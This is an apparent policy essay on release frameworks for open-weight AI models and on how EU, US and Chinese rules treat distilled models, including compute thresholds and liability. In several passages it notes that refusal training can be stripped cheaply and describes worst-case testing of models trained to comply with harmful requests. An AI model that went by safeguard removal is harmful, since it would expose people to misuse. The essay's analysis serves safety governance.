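In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It covers only open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of frontier models. Z.ai releases such models, and the framework cites the release of GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged access. The framework is best read as a proposal from a company with a lot to lose from strict rules, so its support for some restrictions is more notable than its praise for GLM-5.3.

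Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge a release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** covers where people will use the model and who supervises them. With public weights, this could be a hospital, a bank or somebody's bedroom.
- **Threat source** covers who or what could cause harm. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the original developer's.
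- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do in a dangerous field, including after a well-resourced group has trained it further.
- **Societal resilience** is how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through secure software or the screening of DNA orders.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds that amount, so a model that is too dangerous to release one year could be acceptable the next.

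The framework's main claim is that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower measured ability than a closed one. Suppose a company treats a score of 60 on some hazardous task as dangerous. A closed model that scores 50 with its safeguards running is below that threshold, and the company can watch for attempts to get more out of it. If further training could add 15 points, the same model with public weights should count as a 65. To keep the altered version below 60, the company would have to withhold the weights of any model that scored 45 or more without that training.

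The adjustment corrects for testing the wrong version of the model. If a developer trained its model to be as dangerous as possible before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, its result would already include most of those 15 points. Tse and colleagues would still want a wider margin of safety, because a public release reaches all four kinds of user at once and nobody can cut off access for the worst of them.

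The result of the assessment puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable even from altered versions | Publishes the weights, with documentation and some monitoring |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures | Releases in stages, or restricts access to approved users or a hosted service |
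| Red | The model crosses a line for a particular kind of harm | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates again |

A company can use external safeguards to manage yellow-zone risks in a closed model, but public release removes those safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore use the yellow zone mainly to choose a different kind of release. If someone discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the only remaining options are measures by the rest of society, such as repairing vulnerable systems.

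The framework is less clear about how a model leaves the yellow zone. A staged release can end with public weights, but time alone doesn't make a model safer. Publication becomes acceptable only if the developer reduces the model's dangerous abilities, defences improve, or new tests show that the original estimate was too high. Z.ai has shown no reduction in GLM-5.3's abilities, and defences can't have improved much in two weeks. New test results are the most plausible justification, and Z.ai would make a stronger case by publishing them.

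Tse and colleagues also don't say how to combine the four dimensions. They recommend a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each. That is sensible when the dimensions affect each other, but two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer keen to publish could judge resilience optimistically. Resilience also varies between countries, while the weights reach all of them at once. A large bank may be ready for a model when a small town's water company is not, so it seems safer to judge resilience by the weaker of the two.

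### How other proposals compare

The UK AI Security Institute published its list of methods in August 2025, more than a year before the framework. The institute treats release as a continuum and suggests checking who customers are, widening access in stages, and sometimes withholding the weights. Its researchers rated each method using their own best guesses. The list offers a checklist of questions for developers to answer about a particular release, but it doesn't define zones or specify how dangerous a model has to be before a developer should withhold it.

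Thinking Machines proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. Defenders would get hosted access first, to find and fix weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before the company considered releasing the weights. The company stresses that this sequence doesn't have to end in an open release.

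Thinking Machines recently published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final phase of Inkling's training used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so it is partly a distilled model. Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These altered versions were comparable to existing open-weight models on tasks involving hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

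Thinking Machines' marginal-risk assessment of its first models is careful, and it shows that a developer can run worst-case tests on a partly distilled model. However, the versions it describes were only trained to comply with harmful requests, and the test would have been stronger if they had also been trained to be as capable as possible in each dangerous field. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't yet said what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next or pausing a release.

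Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is more specific about some thresholds. It rates a model's risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical, and allows Meta to release a high-risk model only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. For hacking, testers begin with simple challenges and give the model ten attempts at each. If it succeeds on fewer than 75% in every category, it counts as moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally treats it as high-risk and runs harder tests, such as attacking a company-sized network without setting off alarms. One success in ten attempts is enough for a high rating.

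When Meta is considering an open release, it also trains the model in each dangerous field to estimate the model's maximum capability there. The model's safeguards then have to withstand people who can train it further. When Meta publishes the weights of a previously closed model, it updates the model's safety report.

These rules seem to leave little room for opening a model that Meta rates as high-risk in biology. To release such a model, Meta requires evidence that it reliably refuses dangerous requests. Meta gives the example of a model that responds safely to at least 80% of ordinary requests on a biological refusal test and at least 40% under every typical attack. A hosted model could meet that standard, but users can train an open model further, and current refusal training doesn't survive that. A forum post about the framework's 2025 version, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, likewise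 takes Meta's position to mean mostly that it won't publish the weights of models with dangerous capabilities.

| | UK AI Security Institute | Thinking Machines | Meta | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests altered versions before an open release | Recommends it | Did so for Inkling | Requires it | Recommend it |
| Gives auditors full access | One of its top two priorities | Supports access for vetted researchers | Uses outside experts "where appropriate" | Recommend it |
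| Widens access in stages | Yes | Yes, as the central idea | Partly, through limited and closed releases | Yes, for the yellow zone |
| Gives numerical thresholds | No | No | Some | No |

The four agree most clearly that developers should test altered versions of a model before publishing its weights. They agree less about outside checks. An auditor with full access can change the model and look for weaknesses the developer missed, but an expert whom the company consults only when it sees fit may never be able to do this.

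Under Meta's framework, its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk makes the final decision. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised an independent board with the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. This would address one of the main weaknesses of company frameworks if the board gets the test results before the weights are public.

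Meta also releases some model weights while keeping a more advanced model closed. In October 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that the company had recently launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep proprietary. Publishing a weaker model while keeping the strongest one closed gives defenders some experience with the stronger model first. It also makes commercial sense, so the practice alone is weak evidence of how worried a company is.

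Other proposals would keep some weights restricted for longer. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from a European think tank, suggests that developers might eventually give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users for approved purposes. *Beyond the Binary* also proposes a tiered approach and criticises treating openness as a goal in itself. Giving weights to verified users would preserve more privacy and independence than a hosted service, but one of those users could easily leak them, as happened with the first Llama model.

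### An illustration with two invented models

The following example of the framework's zones uses two invented models and invented judgements about them. Model A is a 14-billion-parameter student that learned mathematics and programming from a stronger teacher. Model B is a general model with 700 billion parameters, close to the frontier. The developers have tested both with their safeguards removed.

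| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Home computers, with no supervision | Mostly servers, some of them private |
| Threat source | Anyone with a gaming computer | Mainly professional teams and well-resourced groups |
| Enabling capability | Solves beginners' hacking tasks and knows little specialist biology | Sometimes completes a long attack on a company network |
| Societal resilience | Ordinary security measures stop most of what it can do | Many of the flaws it finds have no fix yet |
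| Compared with other open-weight models | Slightly better than others of its size | Clearly better at building attacks |
| Zone | Green | Yellow |

Model A's developer publishes the weights, test results and a description of the training data. Model B's developer first offers hosted access to software companies and security teams. Six months later, these users have fixed most of the serious flaws they found with the model, and another company has published a model that is nearly as good. The developer repeats the tests, decides that the remaining risk is acceptable and publishes the weights. If the new tests had shown that Model B could reliably break into well-defended networks, the developer would have moved it to the red zone and kept the weights private.

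Suppose Model A's developer then trains it on thousands of Model B's successful attacks, and its hacking score rises sharply but stays below Model B's. Model A could now belong in the yellow zone even when Model B is in the green one, because millions of people could run it at home without anyone noticing. Its developer would have to repeat the assessment, since Tse and colleagues ask for new tests whenever the training data or post-training methods change materially, and distillation changes both.

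Model A's developer might not think the framework applied, since it covers only models near the frontier in dangerous fields. That limit is meant to spare ordinary open-weight projects unnecessary work. But no one can know whether the framework covers a distilled model until someone tests its hacking ability, and a small group may never run that test.

### Objections to staged release

Critics worry that staged release favours large companies. A university group that distills a model in a week can't pay for months of testing and a hosted service, as a company such as Meta can. Large software companies are also the most obvious choice for early access. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes an essay in which Zuckerberg argues that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI. Careful safety rules could give a handful of companies that control if they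 make open release too expensive for everybody else.

The cost of testing can vary by model. Tse and colleagues recommend simplified evaluation for models well below the closed frontier, standard tests for those level with it, and outside audits for any that exceed it. That would exempt most university projects from the expensive stages, and a company that can afford to train a model near the frontier can probably afford to test it. Small groups would still need to find out how their models compare with the frontier, and a public institute or the teacher model's developer could provide a standard set of tests.

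Vetting also excludes people with good reasons to use a model. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. As a well-known company, Hugging Face might have passed a check in time, but an independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains important software might not. People outside the countries where the main AI companies operate could find it especially hard to pass.

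Developers can help defenders whom a restricted release would shut out, without giving everyone the weights. Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects with a GLM model, so a volunteer can benefit without running the model or passing a check meant for security companies. A developer could also accept references from people without an institution, answer requests by a deadline and explain its refusals, as biologists have tried to do with restricted data. These measures would help defenders with a specific task more than people who want to explore a model freely, some of whom make useful discoveries.

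The hardest objection for a single developer to answer is still that a rival may release a similar model anyway. How strong this objection is depends on which models rivals have. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was far better than Kimi K3 at building attacks in August, so withholding it for longer would have kept from attackers a capability they couldn't easily download elsewhere. By early November, Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was much better at hacking than K3. A longer delay by Z.ai alone might therefore have given defenders two or three more months.

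Two or three months would still have been more useful than two weeks, especially for the flaws under embargo. Gaining much more time would require the leading open-weight developers to agree on what a model must not be able to do when they publish it. A shared threshold would also let outsiders judge whether precautions such as Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's cuts to its training data were enough.

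## How laws and governments treat distilled open-weight models

AI developers haven't agreed on a threshold for publishing weights, but lawmakers in Europe and the United States have set their own thresholds. Most depend on how much computing power went into training a model, so a small distilled model can fall well below them even when it is nearly as capable as a much larger one.

### How much computing power distillation uses

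Lawmakers measure training in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. The European Union's main threshold is 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and California and New York use 10²⁶. A common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate for any model:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, compared with about 6 for training. DeepSeek reports training V3, the base of its R1 model, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reports 18 trillion for its Qwen2.5 models. The estimates below for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model also assume that the 800,000 training examples averaged 5,000 tokens, that DeepSeek trained the student on them twice, and that it discarded nine answers for each one it kept.

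| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pre-training the teacher's base model | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Pre-training the Qwen model that became the student | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating the teacher's answers | 3 × 10²¹ |
| Fine-tuning the student on them | 1.5 × 10²¹ |

Distillation used only about 0.1% as much computing power as Alibaba had already used for the Qwen model. The teacher model, R1, was also below every threshold, at about a third of the European figure. Although R1 unsettled the AI industry in January 2025, these laws would not have treated it as a frontier model on the basis of computing power.

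The gap is clearer with a larger teacher. Suppose a company trains a model that uses 400 billion parameters per token on 50 trillion tokens. That takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds both thresholds. The company then distills it into a 14-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even if the teacher generates 32 billion tokens of answers, the student's total is only about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, an eighth of the European threshold and just over 1% of the American one. The teacher would have to generate about 11 trillion tokens to push the student over the European threshold.

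Training compute has practical advantages as a legal test. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a small university group can tell at once that the law doesn't cover its work. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would target risk more directly, but every group would then have to test for those abilities to find out whether the law applied.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is roughly whoever develops a model and puts it on the European market, even for free. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Even the Qwen model on which DeepSeek's smallest distilled model is based slightly exceeds that training threshold.

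Providers must normally do four things:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

The open-source exemption removes the first two obligations. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to get separate permission. GLM-5.3's licence probably wouldn't qualify because it requires a security review for some very large companies. Meta's Llama licence, which also covers DeepSeek's two Llama-based distilled models, has a similar clause for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

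A provider loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the provider can try to rebut the presumption. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to defeat its safeguards. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

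The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It can consider benchmark results and the number of users as well as computing power. This is the most direct way for the EU to regulate a dangerous small distilled model. But the model's capabilities or impact would have to match those of the most advanced models, and models that run on a gaming card have usually been six to twelve months behind them.

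The Act's introduction says that the total should include computing power used to generate synthetic data, so the computing power used to generate a teacher's answers counts towards the student's total. It doesn't mention the computing power used to train the teacher. In the invented example, generating the answers adds 2.6 × 10²² operations, while the 1.2 × 10²⁶ used to train the teacher are left out. A developer who buys answers from a closed model may not know how much computing power was used to generate them.

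Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model also becomes the provider of the new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For the Qwen model in the table, a third is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 250 times what DeepSeek's distillation took. By this test, DeepSeek didn't become the provider of the 32-billion-parameter model it distilled. Alibaba would still answer for the original Qwen model, but nobody would have to document what distillation changed.

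That result is odd, because distillation changed a great deal. The test measures the computing power used for a modification rather than its effect, so it also doesn't cover people who remove refusal training, which takes even less. The guidelines aren't binding, and a court could read the Act differently. The Commission has also called the one-third figure indicative, which leaves it room to change the test.

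The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this total includes later fine-tuning. Developers must publish basic information about these models, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The California Legislature acknowledges in the act, *Artificial intelligence models*, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may become dangerous enough to need further legislation.

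New York's RAISE Act originally covered models made by distilling a frontier model, including by training a smaller model on the larger one's output, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment later removed the distillation clause and a test based on training costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

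The dropped clause would not have covered most of the cheap distillation that spreads reasoning ability, because it applied only to distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing power. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student would cost about $2,000, assuming $2 an hour for a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. The clause might have covered a large student that a company trained from scratch on a frontier model's output.

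The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), doesn't mention distillation. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but doesn't mention the computing power used to generate a teacher model's answers. New York may therefore count even less of the computing power used in distillation than the EU does.

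Neither New York nor California exempts open-weight models. In New York, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which clearly includes publishing the weights. Before deploying a model, a large frontier developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders were involved. Meta or Moonshot would have these duties if it published the weights of a model above the threshold, provided the company met the revenue test and the model was developed, deployed or operating in New York.

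The duties apply only to frontier models, not to a frontier developer's other models. A company could therefore have to give New York a detailed report on a closed teacher but no report on the student it publishes. The law does require large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, which arguably includes distilling a student. But it defines catastrophic risk as an incident in which a frontier model itself does something dangerous, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, so the definition doesn't seem to cover help given by the student.

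New York's definition doesn't count a risk if the model only provides information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not another company's model, to show that its model adds little. This addresses a problem in the marginal-risk debate by preventing successive releases from raising the baseline against which the next one is judged.

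Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. A university group or start-up that publishes a distilled model would probably not need an audit. Audits could still help indirectly by showing whether large companies follow their own rules about open release.

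### Voluntary commitments at the federal level

The federal government has relied mainly on promises. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), describes it as a set of voluntary commitments and says the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported that in December the White House named six companies that had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

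All of them except Anthropic have published open-weight language models, if SpaceX is credited with the Grok models from xAI, which it bought in February 2026. Their auditors could in principle examine how they decide to release these models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list, although they make many of the most popular open-weight models and the usual starting points for distillation.

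### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

The debate in Congress about open weights is largely about China. On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a joint investigation. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigation examined where the models came from, how they were trained and whether developers had distilled them without permission.

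The report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee finds that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best closed ones. It also finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. This claim is stronger than Epoch AI's tentative estimate of what distillation can save, and the committee chairs have a political interest in making it.

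The chairs write that people can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars of computing power. They also cite public reports of break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is one of the clearest public cases linking an open-weight language model to serious harm, but DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service, so the attacker may not have needed the weights.

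The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026, The Record). They also recommend finding out which models organisations are running, sharing information about threats and penalising illicit extraction. These proposals are not binding unless Congress or the administration adopts them.

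The chairs don't object to open weights as such. Their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative", and The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that they urged Trump to back cheaper American models. Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

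This approach may reduce American dependence on Chinese companies, but it does little to prevent misuse. Criminals can download models without a federal contract, and people can remove the safeguards from American models too. More capable American open-weight models would also be available to attackers everywhere.

Distillation makes it hard to write a rule based on a model's nationality. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model is an American Llama model trained on a Chinese model's answers. Thinking Machines, an American company, trained Inkling partly on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A ban on "Chinese models" would have to specify whether it covers either model. The chairs recognise part of the problem, noting that people can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

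### China's guidance

China's main statement on open-source safety is its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is advisory. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, according to the state news agency's report (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how the previous year's version responded to the spread of open-source models and the arrival of reasoning models.

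TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that people may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models, and that developers can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because their safety rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit.

TC260 recommends grading risk by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. None of these criteria depends on training compute, so a small distilled model can still receive a high grade. A widely used one could even rank above a much larger model that few people use. However, developers have no clear numerical threshold to check.

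According to Tse and colleagues' summary, the committee advises open-source developers to work with open-source communities to strengthen rules on disclosing risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who has which security obligations. Version 3.0 of the framework also sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open-source models, according to an interview republished as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar interviewed, accepts that the framework isn't compulsory but expects regulators to use it as a standard for assessing companies.

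China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They cover a company that runs a distilled model as a public chatbot there, but it is less clear whether they cover someone who only posts the weights.

Guidance may still influence what companies do. In December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy with three risk tiers for open-weight releases (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). The lowest tier covers models assessed as less risky than the strongest open-weight models in a reference group, so most small student models would probably fall into it.

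| Rule | Binding? | What decides coverage | Does it reach a small distilled open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Yes | General-purpose use, with 10²³ operations as a guide | Yes if trained from scratch, but usually not if distilled into someone else's model |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Yes | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Only by designation |
| California SB 53 | Yes | 10²⁶ operations | No |
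| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from January 2027 | Mainly large frontier developers | Probably not |
| White House accord | No | Which companies signed | Only through what a signatory promised |
| House chairs' proposals | No | Chinese origin | Perhaps, in federal work and sensitive infrastructure |
| China's Framework 3.0 | No | Use, intelligence and scale | Yes, as advice |

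American policy on dangerous biology research now considers a project's likely consequences instead of relying heavily on a list of pathogens. The closest equivalent in AI law is the European Commission's power to designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the EU AI Act's threshold.

### Who is liable when someone removes a safeguard?

Anyone who uses an altered model to commit fraud or break into a network is responsible under ordinary criminal law. It is much less clear whether the original developer or the person who published the altered copy also has to pay for the harm.

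New York's law largely leaves open whether a developer is liable when a third party removes its model's safeguards and causes a disaster. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only if a large frontier developer breaks duties such as publishing documents, reporting incidents or following its own framework. A developer that met these duties could owe no penalty under the act, even after such a disaster. Victims can't sue under the act, and the developer may argue that somebody else was responsible.

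The reporting duty also fits open weights poorly. Developers must report certain incidents within 72 hours, including an "unauthorized" modification of the weights that leads to death or injury. Most open licences authorise modification, so an altered copy may not count as unauthorized. Developers would still have to report harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a separate ground for reporting, but only if they learned of it.

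The act also preserves duties under other laws, so a victim could sue for negligence. The victim would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The developer would reply that a criminal chose to alter and misuse its model. The victim could answer that people remove refusal training so cheaply and so often that any developer should expect it. No court ruling seems to settle this. A worst-case evaluation could help either side, since it shows both that the developer was careful and that it knew what the altered model could do.

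The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for injury or damage caused by a defect without proving negligence. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it counts as the maker of the modified version. A person who removes safeguards from a model and republishes the model could therefore be liable under the directive even if they are not a provider under the AI Act.

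Courts will have to settle two questions that could limit what victims recover. The first is when a company that gives away weights is acting commercially, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exemption would protect many hobbyists. The second is whether a safeguard that anyone can remove is a defect in the original model. If it is, the developer could be liable even though a third party contributed to the harm. Otherwise, the victim may only have a claim against an anonymous account on a hosting site.
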